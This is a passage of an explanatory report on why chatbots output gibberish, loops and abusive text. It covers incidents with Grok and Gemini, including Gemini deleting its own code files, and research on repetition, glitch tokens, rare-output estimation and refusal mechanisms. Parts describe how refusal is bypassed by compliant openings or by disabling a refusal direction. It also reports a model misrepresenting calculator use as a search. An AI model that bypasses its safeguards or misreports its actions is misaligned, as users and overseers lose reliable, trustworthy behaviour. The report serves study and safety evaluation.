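xAI does not appear to have published a cause. TecnoAndroid found no technical details from the company about what went wrong or how many users it affected. The news site TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault, and xAI did not answer its request for comment, according to Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report.

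The closest thing to an explanation is a post on X in which the Grok account called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch", pointed to a status page that showed no incidents, and advised users to start a new chat. The American Bazaar presents this as a statement by the company. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users*, an incident record with an AI-generated summary, also says xAI acknowledged a temporary bug. But Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* treats the post as a chatbot's reply to a complaint and compares asking a chatbot why it is malfunctioning to "asking a dog to do math". If Gizmodo is right, the post is no better evidence than Gemini's own mention of a "temporary glitch" in 2024.

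Nearly all the words in the quoted replies are common English words, whereas a random draw from a model's whole token list would mostly produce fragments of words, bits of code and characters from other scripts. This suggests that Grok still favoured common English words, even though its replies no longer held to grammar or subject. Several faults could produce this pattern, so the observation narrows the possibilities only a little.

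### Why repetition feeds itself

A model can also produce useless text when the serving software works as its developers intended. The best-known example is repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) drew wide attention to the generic, repetitive text that models write when the software keeps choosing the most likely continuations. The paper introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, partly as a remedy.

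Repetition became less severe as models grew and developers trained them on better examples of instructions and answers. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that it returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These chains contain a lot of backtracking, so the model has many opportunities to return to something it has already written.

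Repetition reinforces itself because the model's output becomes its input. Suppose that one training text in a thousand repeats the same line for ever, and that in all other texts a line is followed by a copy of itself 30% of the time. (The second figure is unrealistically high, but it keeps the arithmetic short.) A predictor that has seen k repeats in a row should put the odds that it is reading one of the endless texts at

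(0.001 / 0.999) × (1 / 0.3)ᵏ

Before any repeats, the predictor should assign a probability of about 30% to the next line being a copy. This rises to 50% after five repeats and 99.6% after ten. A text that has repeated itself ten times really is likely to do so again, and a model that has learned this will continue a loop that it started by accident.

Pipis and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained a small model to walk through a simple branching maze, where each step either moved towards a goal or returned to the start. In one version, each training example had a 0.1% chance of being a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the first junction. These examples were too rare to noticeably affect the early part of a walk, but once the model had looped several times, its probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. Without the looping examples, that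 probability stayed roughly constant.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined attention in real models during a loop. Attention determines how much each earlier token counts towards the scores for the next token. In the models studied, it goes mostly to the first few tokens of the input and to the most recent ones, which normally works well. But in a loop the recent tokens are all copies of the same text, and the model gives them more and more weight. The probability of another copy rises sharply, and the model's internal activations become almost identical from one copy to the next.

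### How a loop starts

Self-reinforcement explains why loops last, but not why they start. Pipis and colleagues argue that imperfect learning is a key cause, and they use the maze to show how it can start a loop. At the junction, the training walks took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but finding the correct branch among five is hard. A model that cannot distinguish the branches splits the 70% evenly, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely option, so software that always takes the most likely option goes back every time, although the training walks usually went forward. On the hard version of the maze, the model reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts under this rule, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

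The researchers' results with real models were consistent with their maze results, though they acknowledge that a maze is much simpler than a mathematical proof. They gave open reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, and counted a reply as looping if the same string of 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. When the software always chose the most likely token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its replies, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose solutions it was trained on, looped in 4%. The small model also looped more often on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

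Duan and colleagues measured looping with their own test, LoopBench, which has 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places, long division and logical paradoxes. They counted loops of both digits and sentences. The table gives the combined rates for some of their models.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 62.0% |
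| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 0% | 4.7% |

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and size. In the LoopBench results, larger DeepSeek models loop less but larger Qwen3 models do not, so looping probably depends on how a model was trained as well as on its size. The two groups also used different problems and settings.

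They agree that a higher temperature reduces looping but doesn't eliminate it. In a version of the hard maze whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, a temperature of 1 got the model out of most loops, but the model still took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner. On LoopBench, loops of digits persisted even at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to reduce loops also makes the model more likely to choose unsuitable tokens.

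### Gemini's self-reproach

A loop is not always gibberish in the strict sense, because the repeated sentence can be clear. Gemini provided an example in 2025, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports to between June and early August. In a June screenshot described in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, Gemini wrote that it was a fool who could no longer be trusted, and then deleted the code files it had created.

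In the most extreme example, Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a programming error. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet, the universe and "all possible and impossible universes", as PC Gamer reported, and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Ars Technica that the company was working on a permanent solution and had already made some updates, according to Windows Central.

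The episode closely resembles the loops that Duan and colleagues describe. They found that loops of sentences tend to follow an impasse, where a model cannot solve the problem but does not stop. Before the exact repetition begins, the model often repeats the same content in different words. Gemini's list of ever larger things that it had disgraced is an example. By monitoring a model's internal activations, Duan and colleagues could predict between 64% and 76% of these loops, usually around 40 sentences before the exact repetition began, but they also raised false alarms in roughly 24% to 34% of normal cases. It is unknown whether the same process occurred in Gemini, since neither Kilpatrick's post nor the spokesperson's reported comments gave a technical cause.

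"Looping bug" is a fair description of the 86 repetitions, but it does not explain why Gemini repeated an expression of self-hatred. A loop can repeat any text, including a line of code or a row of zeros. The message to Reddy was much less repetitive, with five similar sentences, but a loop could not have produced the first of them.

### Tokens that training barely touched

Sometimes an unusual string in the user's input causes the gibberish. Most developers build their token list with byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units of text and repeatedly merges neighbouring ones, so that frequent strings in a sample of text become single tokens. They build the list before they train the model, sometimes from different text than they use for training. A username that appeared thousands of times in the sample can therefore get its own token but hardly ever appear in the training text.

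A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is adjusted during training. If a token rarely appears in the training data, its embedding never becomes meaningful. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives this as the cause of "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that lead models to produce erratic, incoherent or policy-violating text. Rumbelow and Watkins described a famous one, "SolidGoldMagikarp", in a 2023 blog post. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed an automatic way to find such tokens by testing whether a model can repeat them.

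Glitch tokens often cause errors that are harder to notice than gibberish. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "fortawesome", a name connected with a library of website icons. When the name had a space in the middle, a model described the icon library correctly. Without the space, the name was a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. The answer was fluent, and a reader who did not know the name might well have believed it.

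Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens met this definition. These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. Language models are often bad at counting letters, and for 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens, the model failed only the counting task. But the models also failed when the researchers put a sample of the glitch tokens into more realistic tasks, such as answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in code. They failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the sample.

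Their repair replaces the number of a glitch token with the numbers of several ordinary tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model. On average this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens, so the models could usually handle the text itself, and the trouble came from one particular way of encoding it. A cruder repair, which stopped the tokenizer from forming glitch tokens, had side effects. Blocking "rastructure", for example, also prevented the ordinary token "Infrastructure" from forming, and the model then failed on a word it had previously handled.

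Reddy's last prompt, though messy, seems unlikely to have contained a glitch token. "True", "False", "Listen" and blank lines are very common in web text, so a model would have seen them many times in training. Their arrangement was unusual, which is a different problem from an unfamiliar token.

### Reasoning text that looks garbled

Text can also look like gibberish to a reader and still be useful to the model that wrote it. Each token in a chain of thought gives the model another round of computation before it answers, which can help even if the words mean nothing. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that irrelevant filler tokens raised the accuracy of some leading models on synthetic reasoning tasks by up to 13 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence, because filler is not garbled reasoning and the benefit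 varied between models. But it is a reason not to assume that a model has broken down just because its reasoning is unreadable.

### Running the same model correctly

In principle, engineers can tell a serving fault from a fault in the model, because only a serving fault disappears when the same model runs correctly. They feed the exact tokens that the model received, and the reply that it gave, to a copy of the model on a system they trust, then read off the probability of each token in the reply. In the peanut butter example, the trusted copy would give "shoelace" a probability of 0.08%, while the faulty system gave it 46%, which shows that the fault lies outside the weights.

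Anthropic made a comparison like this for the top-k bug, where the same code returned wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. OpenAI's mention of "certain GPU configurations" implies a similar contrast. A loop would also appear in the trusted copy, because after ten repetitions of a sentence it too would give the eleventh a very high probability. The trusted copy would also misread the unfamiliar token "fortawesome".

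The comparison should cover whole sets of probabilities, because two replies from a healthy model can differ by chance. It should also keep the original settings, because a problem that goes away after a software adjustment was not necessarily caused by faulty software. For example, a higher temperature stops many loops, and Tang and colleagues' repair fixes most glitch tokens, although neither changes the weights. Starting a new chat, as Grok's users were advised to do, doesn't identify the cause either. It removes the earlier gibberish from the input, draws new random tokens and may send the request to a different server, so a normal reply afterwards fits almost any explanation.

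Google had the weights of the model that wrote to Reddy, and presumably the full conversation and the settings, so it could have made this comparison, but its public statements do not mention one. The message is some evidence against a numerical fault like OpenAI's, since frequent random errors would not produce sixty words of grammatical abuse on a single theme. One stray token at the start is not a convincing explanation either, because "This" is a normal way to begin an answer to a true-or-false question ("This statement is true"), and a model working correctly would probably have gone on to answer the question. Serving faults that leave the language intact, such as a garbled input or a reply from another user's session, are more plausible. The shared copy of the conversation might not reveal either fault.

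## Rare replies and what chance can explain

A model can write an abusive reply even when the software running it has no fault. Safety training makes such replies rarer, but the softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so any text that the tokens can spell is still possible at that stage. The chance of a particular long text is usually minute, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, notes that whole sequences can have "astronomically small" probabilities. Top-p sampling then sets many of these probabilities to exactly zero, because a reply can't appear if any of its tokens falls outside the set the software keeps.

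Google's remark that language models "can sometimes" produce such replies is therefore true of nearly any chatbot. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) says that because the models are probabilistic, they display rare events, meaning behaviour that is far from typical but highly significant. Whether this explains the message to Reddy depends on how improbable the message was and which part of it was improbable.

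Abusive text used to be much more common. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced 100,000 prompts for testing how readily pretrained models produce toxic text. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a language model of that name, used these prompts with a program that estimates how likely people are to find a text rude or disrespectful. Even after prompts with low scores, at least some of the model's continuations were very likely to count as toxic. The continuations' toxicity closely followed that of the prompts, and this dependence on context affects what later training can achieve.

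### How reward training changes the odds

The usual objective in training by rewards is a compromise: the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the average of log(new/old), where "old" and "new" are a reply's probabilities before and after training and the average runs over the new model's replies. (This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL.) At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. That is only true if the reward minus β × log(new/old) is the same for every reply, and solving for the new probability gives

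new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a complete reply to a given prompt, old(y) and new(y) are its probabilities before and after training, and r(y) is its reward. The larger β is, the less the reward moves the new probabilities away from the old ones. Z is the sum of old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Physicists have long known the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a way of updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The reward can make a reply extremely unlikely, but no finite reward can reduce a positive probability to zero.

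Suppose that β is 1 and that a quiz question can receive only three replies (the numbers are invented):

| Reply | Old probability | Reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 2 | 98.5% |
| Wrong answer | just under 10% | 0 | 1.5% |
| Abusive message | 1 in a million | −8.1 | 4.5 in 100 billion |

In this example, Z is about 6.75, so a reply with a reward of β × log Z, or about 1.9, would keep its old probability. Training makes replies with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The abusive message's reward is 10 below that level, so training multiplies its probability by exp(−10), which is about 0.000045. If a chatbot gave a billion replies a day, all to prompts like this one, the message would still appear about once every 22 days on average.

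The result depends heavily on the reply's probability before training. In a hostile conversation, the starting model might have given an abusive reply a probability of 1%. If that reply's reward is again 10 below the unchanged level, training reduces the probability to about one in 2.2 million. Even if only one in a thousand of the chatbot's replies came from such conversations, it would produce an abusive message in them roughly every two days, about ten times as often as in all its ordinary conversations together.

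The expected number of abusive messages also depends on β. With the same gap of 10, the ordinary conversations would produce about seven abusive messages a day if β were 2, but only one every 1,300 years or so if β were 0.5. Google has not published the values it used for Gemini, so the formula shows that rare abuse is possible but not how rare it should have been.

Real training also only approximates this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the program works with a sample of replies, not all possible ones. A one-in-a-million reply will rarely be in the sample, so its probability changes mostly through what the model learns from similar replies. If the sample contains nothing similar, the reply's probability could fall much less than the formula predicts.

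### Why testing misses rare replies

A developer could try to measure the rate by testing the model many times. If each reply fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent replies is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−qn) when q is small. This chance falls to 5% when qn equals ln 20, or about 3. After n replies without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

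Ten thousand clean replies are weak reassurance about a popular chatbot. They rule out failure rates above about three in 10,000, but at a billion replies a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures daily. The developer would need about 67 billion clean replies to lower the bound to 4.5 in 100 billion. The test prompts would also have to resemble the ones real users send.

OpenAI has tried to solve the last problem with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the final reply from past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write a replacement, and had another model grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor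 of 1.5, which is quite good.

But the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI acknowledges that a million samples would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance of catching it would be about 10%. Predictions about more common behaviour can also be wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live service, not to changes in what users asked.

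### Estimating rates too small to count

Researchers have developed several methods for estimating rates below the 3/n limit. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of the problem. They gave small models random strings of tokens and asked how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They first measured the true rates by running more than four billion inputs for each model and type of input, and selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Then they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so few that simple counting would almost always return zero.

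One group of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the change. If the altered procedure draws an input 1,000 times as often as the original one, each rare output from that input counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Another group, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to numbers computed inside the model and estimates how much of it lies in the region that produces the rare output. Both groups did better than simple counting, and importance sampling did best. But the models had at most four layers, and the rare event was a single token, which is much simpler than a sixty-word message.

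Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, continued this work and found that importance sampling often fails to find any input that triggers the rarest outputs. It then returns an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign that the model never produces them. They also found that their own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate was better when a missed danger counted for much more than a false alarm.

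In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete replies from larger models. They sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the training. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply, comparing a single reply per request, generated by always taking the most likely token, with 10,000 replies at a temperature of 1.

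| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model also graded these replies, and with 10,000 replies per request, even rare grading errors can affect the results. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests. But the actual grader flagged Olmo-3-7B's replies to only 17.9% of the requests, so grading errors probably don't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

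Angell and colleagues then matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled replies from it, and weighted each reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders could not apply it to Gemini. The study also used harmful requests, and a model that occasionally fails to refuse those may never abuse a student who asks about grandparents.

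### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may also want to know what will happen when a model answers far more prompts than anyone has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the "elicitation probability" of each prompt, which is the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is

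1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unwanted reply, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. In other cases, a few prompts account for most of the risk, so the researchers focus on the prompts most likely to produce such a reply.

They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a fairly regular way as the set of prompts grows. If p is the elicitation probability that about one prompt in n reaches, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose −log p is 16 for the worst prompt in 100 and 12 for the worst in 1,000. It has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 9 for the worst in 10,000 and 6.75 for the worst in 100,000. The probabilities rise from about one in 9 million to one in 160,000, then one in 8,100, then one in 850.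 A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts could expect a larger deployment to include a prompt much more likely to elicit the unwanted reply.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which doesn't require generating any replies. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% across all the sizes they tried. Their forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

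Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is a test that reports no failures at all. The main weakness is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, so the researchers did not study what happens when users start sending different kinds of prompts. A forecast based on neatly typed homework questions might be a poor guide to how often a model fails on pasted text with stray labels and blank lines.

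### Was the Gemini message random?

A reader could easily take Google's phrase "can sometimes respond" to mean that the message was an unlucky random draw, though Google never said so. The improbability of the exact wording doesn't tell us much, because the exact wording of an ordinary answer is improbable too. If a model gives each word of an ordinary sixty-word answer a probability of 70%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 2 billion. It is more useful to ask how likely the model was to write any message of this kind.

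The message can't have been sixty separate accidents. If each word had been an independent event with a probability of one in 100, the message would have had a probability of one in 10¹²⁰, and no number of users could make that plausible. Independent accidents would also have produced gibberish, not a coherent message, so the later words must have depended on the earlier ones. The probability is better split into two parts:

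P(hostile message) = P(hostile opening) × P(hostile continuation | hostile opening)

Chance could explain why the model began a hostile message even if that was very unlikely, but it is a poor explanation for the rest of the message if continuing was very unlikely too. The message has nine more sentences after "This is for you, human." If the model had had an even chance of returning to the quiz before each of them, it would have finished only one in 512 of the messages it began. The other 511 would have begun with hostility and then recovered, perhaps by explaining that the first statement is true. Users would probably have shared some of those, so their apparent absence is weak evidence that the continuation was likely. With a 95% chance of staying hostile each time, the model would have finished 63% of the messages it began.

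Some methods for estimating rare replies use the same dependence. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts sampling towards openings that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. In one variant of Angell and colleagues' method, the unsafe model writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. This variant would be of little use if the original model nearly always returned to harmless text.

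The unlikely part of Gemini's opening may have been very short. "This is" could begin a normal answer, and "This is for you" could still lead to something harmless. After "human", few polite continuations remain. If the model gave "for" and "human" a probability of one in 100,000 each when it reached them, and the other opening words were likely, this opening would appear about once in 10 billion replies. At a billion replies a day, that would be once every ten days. So a rare draw at the start, followed by a likely continuation, could explain the reply.

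Top-p sampling would make the chance explanation harder to defend. Suppose that after "This is" the model gave "true", "false" and a few other words a combined probability of 96%. With a threshold of 95%, the software would remove "for", and the message could not begin "This is for". If top-p sampling was in use, every token in the message was among the model's leading candidates at its position. A leading candidate can still have a low probability, because the model may spread its probability over hundreds of tokens. But something must then have made the hostile opening likely enough to remain a candidate. Gemini's settings that day are not known, so this argument is conditional.

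An explanation based on chance also has to cover the other drafts Gemini wrote, if it worked as Google had described. If each of three independent drafts had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hostile, all three would be hostile one time in a billion. Unless all three were hostile, at least one ordinary draft was available, and chance in writing the drafts doesn't explain why Gemini showed Reddy a hostile one.

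Google could check much of this by running the message through a trusted copy of the model. If chance started the hostile reply, one or two early tokens should have very low probabilities and most later ones high probabilities. If the probabilities were fairly high from the start, the conversation or the model's training had made a hostile reply likely, and random sampling explains very little.

### What "isolated" can mean

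Google's word "isolated", which Tom's Guide quoted, could mean that Google knew of only one case, that such replies were rare across all conversations, or that the problem occurred only in this conversation. Each claim needs different evidence. Even if such replies were rare overall, the model may still have been likely to write the message to Reddy.

Two chatbots could each produce one hostile message in 22 billion replies overall. The first has this rate in every conversation. The second is hostile only in one unusual kind of conversation, which accounts for one reply in 11 billion, and there it is hostile half the time. If engineers reran 10,000 times the conversation that led to a hostile message, the first chatbot would almost certainly produce no hostile replies, while the second would produce about 5,000.

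Only the first chatbot fits a purely random failure. Google's phrase "specific to this conversation", taken literally, describes something closer to the second chatbot. Context can make a hostile reply far more likely, and if the context of this conversation did, the cause lies in how the model responded to it.

A failure can be rare even when nothing in the reply is chosen at random. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make models write far too much or repeat themselves. Their software always took the most likely token, so the only randomness they counted was in the choice of prompt. The failures were rare because the prompts that caused them were rare. The estimated rates varied substantially with how the researchers generated prompts, and they stress that such a rate describes the model and the set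 of prompts together. So a provider that reports a rate, or calls a failure isolated, should say which conversations it counted.

A single known case also leaves the overall rate very uncertain. If such messages occur independently, one observed case gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number over the same period. Any cases that users never reported would make the true number higher.

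Google sensibly stopped people from continuing the shared conversation, since any continuation would have kept the hostile message in the model's input. This block would not necessarily have protected a student who pasted a similar quiz into a new chat. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. Similar quizzes could therefore have been much safer or much more dangerous than Reddy's, and testing only his exact conversation would not have shown which.

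## What safety training and output filters cover

Gemini's training should have made the message to Reddy extremely unlikely, and a filter should have blocked it if the model wrote it anyway. The best-known part of safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but Reddy's last prompt was harmless. A failure to refuse therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it could be part of it only if somebody asked for the abuse in a way that the shared copy does not show.

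Refusal training can also make a model mistake a harmless question for a harmful one. A quiz on elder abuse could plausibly cause this. The model usually then apologizes and refuses to answer, which would have annoyed Reddy but not insulted him.

### Training against unprompted abuse

Other parts of training are more relevant to abuse that nobody asked for. Filtering the pretraining data, which Manyika and Hsiao describe, removes some of the text from which a model could learn to write tirades. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of ordinary, polite answers. The fine-tuning examples don't have to mention abuse to make it less likely, because raising the probability that a quiz answer starts with "True" lowers the total probability of all other openings.

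Training by rewards can act on abuse more directly. People comparing two replies nearly always prefer a civil one to an insulting one, so the reward model learns to give insults a low grade. But if both replies to nearly every homework question are polite, those comparisons teach it about accuracy and clarity, and its grade for an abusive homework answer depends on what it learned about abuse elsewhere. That learning should usually carry over, because a tirade is easy to recognise.

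*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on comparisons between replies can teach a model more than refusal. It gives three possible replies to a depressed user who asks for ways to end their life. One supplies methods, another flatly refuses, and the third declines but offers support and a suicide prevention hotline. Counting refusals alone would not distinguish the last two. The researchers removed the existing safety training from four small models, then trained them on pairs of replies that automatic graders had scored for both safety and helpfulness. Safety improved by 41% on one group of tests and 35% on another, and the models stayed about as helpful. The training prompts were all attempts to elicit harmful replies, so the results don't show how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary conversations.

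A model may also keep its ability to write abuse after preference training. A common version of this training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO bypassed the toxicity a model had acquired in pretraining but did not erase it.

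### Why refusal training is imperfect

Researchers have studied refusal much more than unprompted abuse, and some of their findings apply to both. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, proposes two general reasons why safety training fails. One is that developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and these aims can conflict. Training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it may answer a harmful request that looks mostly harmless.

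The other reason is that safety may generalise less widely than ability. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in an unusual form without applying its safety training to it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further experimental support for this explanation.

The gap varies by model. Orgad and colleagues scored replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless or a refusal) to 1 (fully harmful and specific). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.03 in English and 0.11 in languages with little training text, so its safety training seems to have been less effective in those languages. But two larger Qwen2.5 models scored slightly lower in those languages than in English. Translation can also make a request harder for a model to answer, which would lower its score even if safety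 training had no effect.

A gap in generalisation could explain the Gemini message, as training on tidy questions might not have fully prepared the model for two pasted quiz items with stray labels and blank lines. A conflict between helpfulness and safety can't explain it, because the correct quiz answers would have been both helpful and safe.

Orgad and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2024), among others, for the view that refusal is a fairly superficial behaviour, which may depend largely on the first few tokens of a reply. Many refusals open with the same phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and the rest of the refusal usually follows. If the reply opens by complying instead, the most likely continuation may be the harmful answer.

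More recent results suggest that safety training affects little beyond a reply's opening in some models, but not all. Orgad and colleagues tested how models continued a reply that already had a compliant opening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused, or at least added a warning, in only 35% of cases. For both Qwen2.5 models the figure was 87%, so their safety training clearly affected more than the opening. A model that can recover from a harmful opening might also recover from a hostile one, though Gemini did not recover after "This is for you, human."

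Arditi and colleagues (2024) found an even simpler basis for refusal, which Orgad and colleagues summarise as a single direction in the model's internal activity. This activity consists of thousands of numbers at each token, and a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across them. The strength of one such pattern largely determines whether the model refuses.

Later work broadly supports this but refines it. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and Orgad and colleagues removed refusal by changing weights in only five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of the total. But Zhao and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that models encode harmfulness and refusal in different directions. A model can therefore encode a request as harmful and still comply with it.

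### The weights behind harmful replies

Refusal explains why a model doesn't write harmful text, but not how it writes that text when it doesn't refuse. Orgad and colleagues studied this question by removing weights and observing what the model could no longer do, much as neurologists learn about the brain from patients with injuries.

They first disabled refusal in each model and collected its harmful replies to several hundred requests. They then gave every weight W a score:

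score = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the model's prediction penalty on the harmful reply, computed as in pretraining, and ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the penalty by roughly the negative of the score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a rate of −0.02 has a score of 0.5 × (−0.02) = −0.01, so setting it to zero should raise the penalty by about 0.01 and make the harmful reply slightly less likely.

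The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and set the remaining selected weights to zero. This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

To measure the models' ability to produce harmful replies rather than their willingness, the researchers kept refusal disabled and gave each reply a compliant opening. Removing the selected weights reduced the harmfulness score by 82% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 95% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 91% in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on requests like those used to select the weights. These figures are for removals that lowered the score on a trivia test by at most five percentage points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had essentially no effect.

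The removal had a weaker effect on a separate set of harmful requests. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still scored 0.46. These two models therefore kept a substantial part of the ability, although the smaller Qwen model scored only 0.13.

Different types of harm share some of these weights. When the researchers selected weights using only requests for malicious software, removing them also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. However, the method doesn't find a separate set of weights for every ability. It could not isolate factual knowledge, because removing the weights behind trivia answers also damaged the model's ability to write harmful replies, roughly in proportion.

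The ability to write harmful text was also partly separate from the ability to understand it. In one test, removal cut Llama's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04, while the average rating of its explanations of why requests were harmful fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5. But removal also raised the share of harmless requests that Llama labelled as harmful from 2% to 32%, and the share of ordinary personal finance questions it refused from about 2% to 70%.

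With refusal disabled and these weights removed, a model often produced incoherent text, such as one letter repeated over and over. Changing a model's weights can therefore produce gibberish even when the hardware works correctly. Gemini's message was fluent, so it doesn't look like the result of this kind of damage.

### Suppressed or reorganised

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training concentrates the ability to write harmful text in fewer, more separable weights. Their best evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from successive stages of training. The table shows the model's average harmfulness score with refusal disabled, and how much the researchers could reduce that score without lowering the model's result on the trivia test by more than ten percentage points.

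| Last stage of training | Harmfulness score before removal | Reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|
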